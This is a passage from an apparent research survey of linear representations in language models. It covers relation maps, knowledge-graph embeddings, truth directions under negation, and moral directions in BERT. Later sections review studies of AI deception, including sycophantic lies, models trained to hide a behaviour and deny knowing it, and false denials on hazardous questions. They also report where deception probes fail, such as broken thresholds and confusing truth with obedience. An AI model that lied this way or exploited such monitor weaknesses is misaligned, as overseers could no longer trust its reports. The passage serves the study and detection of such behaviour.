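Linear maps can capture relations with many possible answers when they learn from many more facts than an LRE does. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* tested such maps by having them pick the answer from the whole vocabulary. Their mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for a right answer ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on, was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.58 for facts about companies.

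Rohweder and colleagues also tested what each part of an LRE contributes. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model answered both questions correctly. The capital LRE got 12 of the 22 capitals right. When they kept its offset but replaced its matrix with the one from the largest-city LRE, it still got 12 right. The offset alone got none. The offset apparently steers the output toward capitals rather than largest cities, while the matrix supplies information about the particular country.

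In a two-answer relation, the offset shrinks to the constant c, which sets how high an act must score before the map outputs "good". All information about the act itself has to come through w. If the finding about prominence carries over, w should work best on acts whose verdict is the first thing people would mention, such as murder, and less well on acts such as taking the last seat on a bus. The entity lens can't test this, because its prompt only makes sense for named things such as people and cities.

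### Truth and subjectivity as relations

Valer and colleagues come closer to evaluative judgment. For thousands of sentences, they asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B what language the sentence is in, what tense it has, whether it is true, and whether it states a fact or an opinion. They trained a probe to reproduce the model's answer probabilities from its hidden state for the sentence without the question.

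Agreement in the table measures how often the probe's top answer matches the model's at a middle layer. The collapse score checks for trivial cases.

| Question | Possible answers | Agreement, Llama | Agreement, Gemma | Collapse, Llama | Collapse, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Tense | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| True or false | 2 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
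| Fact or opinion | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

For comparison, probes trained on shuffled hidden states scored 0.49 on truth and 0.47 on subjectivity in Llama. So truth passes in both models, but subjectivity passes only in Llama. Llama passed even with twenty possible answers, which suggests that a linear map can handle a fair number of answers given enough training examples.

The collapse score guards against a model that gives the same answer to everything. Such a model is perfectly linear in a useless sense, because a probe can set all its weights to zero and put the answer in the constant. A model that called every act "bad" would have a perfectly linear verdict relation. The score is

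collapse = 1 − H(average of the answers) + average of H(answer)

where each answer is a set of probabilities and H is its entropy, scaled so that 0 means complete certainty and 1 means an even split. Suppose a model is certain every time, and says "fact" for half the sentences and "opinion" for the other half. The average of its answers is an even split, so the first H is 1. Each single answer is certain, so the second term is 0, and the collapse score is 0. If the model is certain that every sentence is a fact, both terms are 0 and the score is 1. Gemma's 0.91 on subjectivity is close to this, so its result there says almost nothing about linearity.

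A probe can also match a model's answers when the answers are wrong. On subjectivity, Llama's answers scored 0.63 against the correct labels, slightly below the 0.64 for always giving the most common label. The probe still matched those answers with a score of 0.88. On moral questions, a linear probe might likewise accurately reproduce a model's confused idea of what is wrong.

Valer and colleagues also varied the wording. They asked about truth with three pairs of answer words: "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", and "Yes" and "No". At the middle layer, agreement stayed between 0.93 and 0.94 in Llama and between 0.90 and 0.92 in Gemma, although the wording mattered more in Gemma's earlier layers. When they translated the question about language, agreement fell by 6.7 points in Llama for Italian, and by 12.5 points on average in Gemma for Italian and Spanish. The truth result supports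 a linear account, but only to a limited extent. Each wording had its own probe, so the experiment shows that every wording has a direction, but not whether they share one.

### When one subject has several answers

Many moral questions have more than one right answer. If the question is what is wrong with cheating a friend at cards, "it is dishonest" and "it is disloyal" are at least two of them. Researchers who store databases of facts as vectors ran into the problem of multiple right answers years before anyone looked for linear relations in language models.

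The best-known example is TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, proposed as a way of guessing facts that are missing from a database. TransE learns a vector for every entity and every relation, such that subject plus relation lands close to object:

s + r ≈ o

Part of their motivation was that earlier word vectors had represented "capital of" as a shift of this kind. But "capital of" is a one-to-one relation. *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) points out that if the same shift r takes a subject s to two answers, so that s + r = o₁ and s + r = o₂, then o₁ = o₂. *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Flexible Translation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Michael Jackson, whose songs "Beat It", "Billie Jean" and "Thriller" would all have to share one vector.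 Likewise, if an act is both dishonest and disloyal, a shift from acts to what is wrong with them would have to give "dishonest" and "disloyal" the same vector.

TransE is only trained to bring s + r close to o, so in practice the objects end up close together but not identical. This still hurts its accuracy. Feng and colleagues report that, on a set of facts from the database Freebase, TransE ranked the right object in its top ten 43.7% of the time for one-to-one relations and 19.7% for one-to-many relations. Only 24% of the relations in that set were one-to-one.

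Later methods loosen the requirement. TransH (Wang and colleagues) removes one direction from the subject and object vectors, a different one for each relation, before applying the shift. Two songs can then differ along the removed direction. This raised the one-to-many score to 30.1%. TransF (Feng and colleagues) requires only that s + r point the same way as o, so the songs' vectors can differ in length, and it reached 59.8%. *A Survey of Knowledge Graph Embedding and Their Applications* (Choudhary, Luthra and colleagues, 2021) also describes RotatE, which replaces the shift with a rotation. A rotation can represent relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage, but it still sends each subject to a single point.

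Using matrices doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) looks for two matrices, L and R, such that Ls + Ro is zero for related words and clearly not zero for unrelated ones. It tests this on 40 word relations, using vectors from three models. The error was zero for grammatical relations such as a noun and its plural, which are one-to-one. It was around 0.33 for simple opposites, and between 1.1 and 1.3 for the relation between parts and wholes, which is strongly many-to-many.

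Their definition itself explains much of this pattern. Take three true pairs:

L·India + R·Hindi = 0

L·India + R·English = 0

L·Jamaica + R·English = 0

Subtracting the second line from the first and adding the third gives L·Jamaica + R·Hindi = 0, so the method has to classify Hindi as a language of Jamaica, whatever vectors the model uses. By the same arithmetic, it would have to classify cheating a stranger at cards as disloyal. Similarly, the zero errors are less impressive than they sound, because with 100 or 200 related pairs and at least 600 numbers to describe each pair, suitable matrices nearly always exist for a one-to-one relation.

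What goes wrong is that the subject and the object contribute separately and the method adds up their contributions. Multiplying them avoids the problem. A bilinear score gives every possible pair a number,

score(s, o) = sᵀMo

and a pair counts as related if its score is high enough. Nothing now prevents one subject from having high scores with several objects. Choudhary and colleagues trace this idea to a method named RESCAL, which learns a full matrix M for each relation. Its cheaper descendant DistMult allows M to have non-zero numbers only on its diagonal. The score is then the same with s and o exchanged, so if Brutus betrayed Caesar, Caesar also betrayed Brutus.

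The rank of M, roughly the number of independent comparisons in it, limits which sets of answers are possible. If M has rank 1, the score is a single number for the act times a single number for the reason, and we can take a positive score to mean that the reason applies. Cheating a friend is both dishonest and disloyal, so the numbers for "dishonest" and "disloyal" must have the same sign. But cheating a stranger is dishonest and not disloyal, which requires opposite signs, so no choice of numbers gives all four answers. With rank 2, the score can use a separate product for each reason, so all four answers are possible. In a language model, the rank can be as high as the length of the hidden state, which is enough for far more reasons than moral philosophers usually list.

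More flexibility doesn't guarantee better results. In tests by Bordes and colleagues on the same Freebase facts, RESCAL had 87.8 million parameters and TransE had 0.8 million. TransE still ranked the right entity in its top ten slightly more often, 47% of the time compared with 44% for RESCAL.

An LRE already has this bilinear form. It produces one output state per subject, but the score it gives a word is

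uᵀ(βWs + b) = sᵀ(βWᵀ)u + bᵀu

which is a bilinear score with M = βWᵀ, plus a term that depends only on the word. One output state can therefore score "dishonest" and "disloyal" almost equally high. Faithfulness misses this because it looks only at the top word. If the model scores the two words at 5.0 and 4.9 and the map scores them at 4.9 and 5.0, the map counts as wrong, though it is nearly perfect. If the map scores them at 5.0 and −2, it counts as right and has lost an answer.

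Comparing all the probabilities can show differences that comparing only the top answers misses. Valer and colleagues trained a second kind of probe to match only Llama's top answer on whether a sentence is true. It agreed with Llama about as often as their main probe did (0.93 against 0.94), but its probabilities were about ten times further from Llama's on the measure they used (0.43 against 0.04). A moral test with several acceptable answers needs to compare all the probabilities, or at least check the top few words.

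### A verdict that depends on two things at once

A linear account can also fail for a single verdict, if that verdict depends on how an act and its context combine. For example, someone might know about either a friend's secret or a hidden danger, such as a gas leak, and either reveal or conceal it. Let a be 1 for revealing and 0 for concealing, and let d be 1 for a danger and 0 for a secret.

| | Confidence (d = 0) | Danger (d = 1) |
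|---|---|---|
| Conceal (a = 0) | good | bad |
| Reveal (a = 1) | bad | good |

Logicians know the pattern as exclusive-or: the act is bad if exactly one of a and d is 1. Suppose a linear score pa + qd + c is positive for good acts and negative for bad ones. The four cases require

c > 0 and p + q + c > 0

p + c < 0 and q + c < 0

Adding up the first line gives p + q + 2c > 0, and adding up the second gives p + q + 2c < 0. These can't both be true, so a linear function of the two features can get three of the four verdicts right, but not all four. Along the direction for "reveals" alone, good and bad acts have the same scores, so the AUROC is 0.5.

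One extra feature fixes this. If the hidden state also contains the product ad, which is 1 only when someone reveals a danger, then the score

1 − 2a − 2d + 4ad

is 1 for both good acts and −1 for both bad ones. As with relations that have several answers, adding fails and multiplying works. The model doesn't need anything elaborate to compute the product. A feed-forward block can calculate a + d − 1 and replace negative results with zero, which leaves 1 when a and d are both 1, and 0 in the other three cases. That step is non-linear, but once the layer has added its result to the hidden state, a linear probe can read the verdict from there.

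Whether a probe succeeds therefore depends on which layer and token it is applied to. A verdict of this kind should be unreadable at layers before the model has combined the act with the context, and may be easy to read a few layers later. In "She told his employer about the gas leak", the state at "employer" can't contain the verdict, because the gas leak hasn't been mentioned yet. Researchers also need many different secrets and dangers, with some held back for testing, because real hidden states contain much more than a and d, and any four sentences are easy to separate in thousands of dimensions.

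Results from actual models are compatible with this order of events. In Llama, Valer and colleagues found that language and tense were easy to read from the early layers, while agreement on truth and subjectivity rose until the middle layers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes a small model in which each answer is linear in the subject's vector, but a non-linear feed-forward block selects the answer that fits the relation. An LRE that starts from a middle layer approximates only the computation after that layer, so even a perfect score would not show how the model reached its state there. For a moral verdict, the model may already have done most of the weighing of act against context by then.

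## True statements and honest answers

Negation is a common case in which a verdict depends on two things, here whether the city is in the named country and whether the sentence contains "not". "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is in Australia" is false, but adding "not" to both swaps the verdicts. A direction that encodes only whether the city and country belong together will rank plain sentences correctly but negated ones backwards. Early work on truth directions had this problem.

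### Truth directions and the word "not"

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) recount the debate over truth directions in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark presented evidence that a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones, and that its direction also works on other topics and sentence structures. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that earlier truth probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) replied that truth occupies two dimensions. True statements differ from false ones in the same way along one direction, whatever the form of the sentence, while the difference along the other changes sign when the sentence contains "not".

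Some algebra shows when a probe will reverse. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The two-dimensional account then amounts to

hidden state ≈ m + t·g + t·p·q

where m is an average state, g is the general truth direction and q is the one that depends on negation. Among affirmative sentences, true and false states differ by 2(g + q). Among negated sentences they differ by 2(g − q). A difference-of-means probe fitted on affirmative sentences points along g + q, so on negated sentences the gap between its scores for true and false statements is proportional to

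(g + q)·(g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

The probe still works if g is longer than q. Its accuracy falls to chance if they are equally long, and its predictions reverse if q is longer.

Poulis and colleagues found all three stages in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fitted a probe at every layer, using sentences that place a city in a country. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences. But on negated sentences, the AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that depends on negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction accounted for more. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional picture as a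 stage in the model's processing rather than a lasting property of truth.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain the failures differently. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary, and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. This may be right, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and tested only one layer per model. In Llama-3.1-8B they tested layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. The choice of layer could explain some of the smaller models' apparent weakness.

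Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements transfer quite well. Bao and colleagues tested such probes on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". All of them beat chance in Llama-3.1-8B, although on three topics they did better with "and" than with "or". On multiple-choice exam questions, probes trained on plain statements mostly did better than probes trained on the exam questions. On trivia questions, keeping only the answers that a probe classed as true raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. The distinction could not have come from the probes alone, because in a copy of the model with random weights they scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a topic where they had scored 1.0 in the trained model.

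### When the model has to work out the answer

Those statements mostly require recall. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. A probe trained on these reached an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on the same kind of sentence with two cities began to do worse on lists of three and reached only 0.57 on lists of five, probably because two cities can be compared without counting.

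Arithmetic gave a similar result. A probe at layer 25 separated correct from incorrect sums when they had one operation, but with two or three operations the hidden states for correct and incorrect sums were thoroughly mixed. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could solve these problems when asked. The probe's failure on the longer problems may mean that the model never computed the answer, rather than that it stored the answer in a non-linear form. A probe's failure on moral judgments that take several steps of weighing would be ambiguous in the same way.

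Asking the model to judge a statement also changes the direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and fitted new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones, and at some layers the old probes lost much of their accuracy on the new prompts. But different ways of asking gave closely aligned directions. This suggests that the question wordings used by Valer and colleagues may also share a direction, which they left open by fitting a separate truth probe for each wording.

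Adding a question also helped probes trained on arithmetic transfer to simple factual statements. Without a question, a probe trained on one-operation sums scored 0.96 on these statements, and one trained on two-operation sums did poorly. With a question, they scored 1.0 and 0.96. Prompts that end in "is morally" also call for a judgment, so a direction fitted on them may differ from whatever is present when a model only reads about an act.

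### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, moved from different topics to different kinds of truth. Four of their five kinds consist of paired statements:

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
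| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |

The fifth kind is "ethical truth", which they define as behaviour that people generally recognise as ethical. Their example is telling a jury the correct information. The items are 4,000 short scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, so "true" here means that the conduct is labelled acceptable in the benchmark.

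The prompts complicate this definition. Each one describes an act and continues with the reply "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", and the probe reads the hidden states of the reply. But a correct reply can describe unethical conduct, as when "This is wrong" follows a description of theft. If the labels follow the conduct, transfer from facts to ethics would mean that the model represents good behaviour somewhat as it represents true statements. If they follow the correctness of the reply, transfer would mean only that the model represents whether a moral statement is correct somewhat as it does for a factual one. The definition suggests that the labels follow the conduct, but the prompts suggest that they follow the correctness of the reply, so the result is weak evidence that goodness and truth share a direction.

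In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well among all five kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. By this test, the truth direction is consistent and independent of content, at least for simple statements.

### A true statement is not always an honest one

An honest answer states what the speaker believes, which may differ from what is true. An engineer who sincerely calls a bridge safe, unaware of a crack, is honest but wrong. A liar with bad information can say something true by accident. A model's beliefs are harder to establish than an engineer's, so researchers usually treat the answers a model gives consistently, in settings with no incentive to lie, as its beliefs.

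Ying and colleagues built two datasets in which the usual relationship between truth and honesty may not hold. For one, a dataset of sycophantic lies, they asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with an introduction from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the switch as a lie. The model switched only 8.5% of the time. For comparison, they used cases where the expert agreed with the model's original answer and the model kept it.

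In the other dataset, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user expects falsehoods, so the researchers count true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on both sets, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

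The score of 0.28 is partly a result of the labels. A probe trained on the inverted set learns to classify true statements as dishonest, and one that had learned only this would have scored 0. A probe that tracked only truth should likewise have scored close to 0 on the inverted set. The truth probe scored 0.55, so the instruction to pretend must also have disturbed the truth direction.

Sycophancy is a more serious failure, because sycophantic lies are often plainly false. Ying and colleagues got about the same results when they used only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so that every lie was also a false answer. The probes may fail partly because the questions are hard, since truth directions are weak when a model has to compute the answer. But difficulty can't explain everything, because chat training also seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like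 other falsehoods. Factual probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama's 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, before the training that turns them into chat assistants, and 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

A probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each as the best probe for that set. This is impressive because an honest statement is true under normal conditions but false under the instruction to pretend. That is another exclusive-or pattern, so the hidden states must contain some feature that combines truth with the instruction. However, the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on, so its success does not show that it would detect a new kind.

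### Comparing truth directions

Truth directions with a cosine close to zero sometimes transfer almost perfectly. To explain this, Ying and colleagues weighted the cosine by how much the hidden states vary:

weighted cosine of a and b = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much each pair of numbers in the hidden state varies together. Suppose hidden states have two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 1 and 0.0001. One probe has the weights (1, 10) and another has (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is −0.98, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But the second number varies so little that both probes rank statements almost entirely by the first. Their weighted cosine is (1 − 0.01) / (1 + 0.01), or 0.98.

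In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions accounted for most of the variation. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Much of this success follows from the formula. aᵀΣb is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between those scores on the test data. One probe in each pair was trained on the kind of data used for the test and separates it almost perfectly, so any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores will nearly always separate the data too. Still, the measure is a useful warning that two judgments may have something in common even when their ordinary cosine is low. The almost perpendicular directions that Poulis and colleagues found may be more similar in practice than they look,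 although the lost accuracy is real.

### Why the general direction steers badly

Ying and colleagues found that a direction able to detect every kind of truth is not the best one for making a model more truthful. They looked for general directions by training a probe on all the datasets, removing its direction from the hidden states, and repeating. They then removed these general directions, along with others that several datasets shared, and trained new probes on one dataset at a time. Most of the resulting specific directions still worked well on their own dataset but were close to chance on the others.

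When added individually to a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the specific directions raised the probability of the correct answer to factual questions, relative to a plausible wrong answer, by about 5% on average. They did this mostly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction lowered this ratio by about 7%, because it made both answers more likely but increased the wrong answer's probability by a larger factor.

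These effects are small, and a test made up of factual questions favours directions fitted on facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. But Ying and colleagues also suggest a deeper explanation, that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones. Suppose true and false facts sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and honest and sycophantic answers sit at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) separates both pairs, even though nothing in this toy example represents truth in general. Adding (1, 1) to a factual statement also moves it along the sycophancy axis, which may have an unrelated effect.

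Other evidence suggests that models represent truth along several partly shared directions, rather than along a single direction or a separate one for each kind of truth. When Ying and colleagues erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, probes for the other kinds remained perfect on their own data, but they now transferred to only some of the other kinds. In the best fit to this pattern, most directions were each shared by three to six kinds of truth or lie. An apparent single direction for moral verdicts could likewise be several directions, each shared by only some moral topics, and a probe's high scores on many topics would not rule this out.

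### Probes for deception

Deception probes are meant to detect whether the speaker is being honest, rather than whether the statement is true. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) proposed a popular method in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. It pairs the same statement, such as the beginning of a sentence about the blue whale, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the model's hidden states for all but the last few tokens of the statement. Because the statement is identical in both cases, the probe can only use differences caused by the instruction.

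According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that sets the threshold. Correcting it reduced the catch rate to 73.2%.

The subject of a lie seems to matter little to whether a probe can detect it. In a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography, and the probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly in science and history. The test was easy, though, because every lie followed a request to play a fiction game and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise the request, as the paper points out. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence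 in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of training facts explained 2.5% of the variation in the probes' scores, while the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6%.

How well a probe detects lies depends heavily on the kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe built with the standard recipe on ten deception datasets with Gemma-2-9B. Its AUROC was 0.984 when the model had to convince someone of a falsehood in a game, but 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure, many of them in a role such as company spokesperson. The average over all ten was 0.689. The best single replacement raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797. Choosing probes after seeing their scores exaggerates the benefit, but the best probe on one half of a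 dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

A probe trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Almost every kind of deception therefore has a direction, but the directions usually differ. There may not be many distinct directions, though. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 kinds of deception, and those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave highly correlated scores.

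### Lying about what one knows

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes averaged 0.983 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.732 on other kinds. Six of the 30 transfers were below chance.

The hardest set comes from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers written by four open models. In this set, a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question that it has already shown it can answer. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained five types of probe on other lies and tested them on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B's false denials. The AUROC was between 0.12 and 0.19, so the probes usually ranked the lies as more honest than the honest answers. A probe trained on this set reached about 0.95. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents false denials in the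 opposite way to ordinary fabrications.

Al Zami and colleagues' results suggest less dramatic explanations. A probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.109 on Llama's false denials at layer 20, but 0.936 at layer 40. As with negation, the sign depended on the layer. The lies and honest answers also differed in wording, since 125 of Llama's 139 lies denied knowledge, whereas most of the honest answers claimed it. Checking only whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without looking inside the model. A direction that responds to the words "I do not know" could therefore score very high or very low, depending on its sign, without detecting dishonesty.

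To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues looked only at answers that were exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They tested directions computed from role-play by subtracting the average hidden state of honest characters from that of deceptive ones. The three main directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, no better than the best random directions, which reached 0.733.

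A knowledge direction did somewhat better. It is the difference between the average hidden states when a denial follows questions the model could answer and when the same denial follows questions nobody could answer. On the identical answers, it scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral. It barely beat random directions in Qwen and did not beat them in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The lies and the honest denials still answered different questions, so some of the signal may come from the topic. If the result holds up, a direction for knowledge detects these lies better than a direction for deceptiveness does.

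### From a lie to its honest counterpart

If a single vector b leads from any lie to its honest counterpart, it should be part of the average difference between honest and deceptive answers for every kind of lie k. But that difference includes more than honesty:

difference for kind k = b + cₖ

Here cₖ stands for everything else that distinguishes the two sets of answers, such as their wording or the instructions that produced them. When a difference-of-means probe for one kind of lie meets another kind, the gap between its average scores for honest and deceptive answers is

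(b + c₁)·(b + c₂) = ‖b‖² + b·c₁ + b·c₂ + c₁·c₂

If c₁ and c₂ were zero, this could never be negative. Transfer well below chance therefore counts against the idea that the whole difference is shared. It does not rule out a shared b, because a large negative c₁·c₂ can make the result negative even when b is shared. A fair test has to make the honest and deceptive answers as similar as possible in everything except honesty.

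von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, come closest to this. They had models answer factual questions as themselves and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the ordinary version of the test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognising the character's prompt. In the stricter version, both the true and the false answer follow the character's prompt.

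They also checked whether probes confuse truth with obedience. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the correct sum in round brackets with a wrong sum in square ones. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
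| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Every probe does well when the prompt reveals the answer. With the prompt held constant, two of them fall below chance. All but the last score below chance when answering truthfully means disobeying an instruction, which suggests that much of what they detect is compliance. The last probe, von Klinski and colleagues' own, was trained partly on questions whose instructions require a false answer, so that obedience no longer correlates with truth. This training was designed to produce the probe's perfect score on obedience, but its 0.976 on characters absent from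 the training data is a real success.

This is good evidence for a shared direction, though more for truth than for honesty. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even if the answer fits the character's beliefs. A model playing a flat-earther says something false, but it isn't clear that it is deceiving anyone. There are also signs of further confusions, since on Gemma 4 31B the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed all the checks for known confusions almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

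Lies that a model has learned through training are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide a behaviour or a belief. To confirm that the models were lying, they checked the models' written reasoning for the hidden information. One model treats the user as a woman. It uses feminine grammar when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when asked. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.91 on lies that a prompt had requested and 0.75 on the trained lies. For a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?", the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.75. The directions still carried some information, but the usual thresholds no longer worked well. Balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly, where chance is 0.5) fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the first probe and from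 0.81 to 0.65 for the second.

All of these tests read the model, but the claim that one vector turns lies into honest answers is about changing it. Al Zami and colleagues ran a small steering experiment with 27 scenarios in which Llama had a reason to hide an awkward fact. When they added a direction from honest to deceptive characters, the average disclosure score fell from 0.48 to 0.20, where 1 means full disclosure. Two random directions had no such effect. One vector can therefore make a model more secretive in varied situations. But the steered answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the vector may have changed the model's style of speaking, and its honesty only as a result. The reported effect also runs from honesty to concealment, while the linear account requires that subtracting the vector from a lie about a bridge produce the truth about the same bridge.

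## Whether moral verdicts share one direction

Models seem to represent truth along several partly shared directions, but the first evidence on right and wrong pointed to a single direction. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) reported a "moral direction" in BERT, and much of the work since has been about what such a direction measures.

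### The moral direction in BERT

Schramowski and colleagues put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into several questions each, such as "Should I lie?", and averaged the vectors for each verb's questions. The vectors came from SBERT, a version of BERT trained further to represent a whole sentence as a single vector. The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the averaged vectors varied most, and took this as the moral direction. A phrase's moral score is how far its vector extends along this direction, scaled so that "killing people" scores −1.

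The scores predicted people's opinions well. They correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 online participants, who answered yes or no to 117 questions of this kind. The direction also correctly identified the more acceptable of two similar scenarios, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, in 84% of 966 pairs from ETHICS. None of these pairs had been used to find the direction. The scores also depended somewhat on context, since "killing" scored −0.9 and "killing time" 0.4. But "eating meat" scored −0.6, although the students were evenly divided about it and most of the online participants approved.

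Although principal component analysis uses no labels, the choice of verbs made moral value likely to be the largest difference among BERT's vectors. Schramowski and colleagues had chosen the verbs partly because earlier work rated them as very good or very bad. The moral direction accounted for 26% of the variation among these verbs. With randomly chosen verbs, the first component accounted for 15% on average, and its scores correlated with people's answers only moderately or not at all.

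*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), which shares some authors with the original paper, applied the method to five languages and found further problems. The method mostly failed on models without the extra sentence training. In English, the scores of the multilingual model XLM-R correlated with people's answers at −0.30 before this training and 0.86 after it, so the training may have created part of the direction.

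The scores also depended heavily on single words. XLM-R scored "Traitors like you!" at 0.72, probably because "like you" sounds friendly, and the German "Pures Gift" (pure poison) at 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word. Negation was also a serious problem, so Hämmerl and colleagues removed "not" and "never" from two questionnaire items and reversed the sign of the scores. These errors suggest that the direction measures, at least in part, how pleasant the words in a sentence are.

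### Three explanations for a moral component

Liga and colleagues ask whether the apparently moral parts of newer models respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

- If a component responds to moral content, it should matter more for theft than for bad manners, with or without the word "morally".
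- If it responds to any judgment of conduct by a norm, it should matter equally for both, again with or without the word.
- If it responds to the word, it should matter for any topic when the word is present, and for none when it is absent.

To test these predictions, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators chose the intended better version and at least four identified the intended kind of standard (moral, some other norm, or none).

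| Kind of pair | Pairs kept | Words both versions share | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking |
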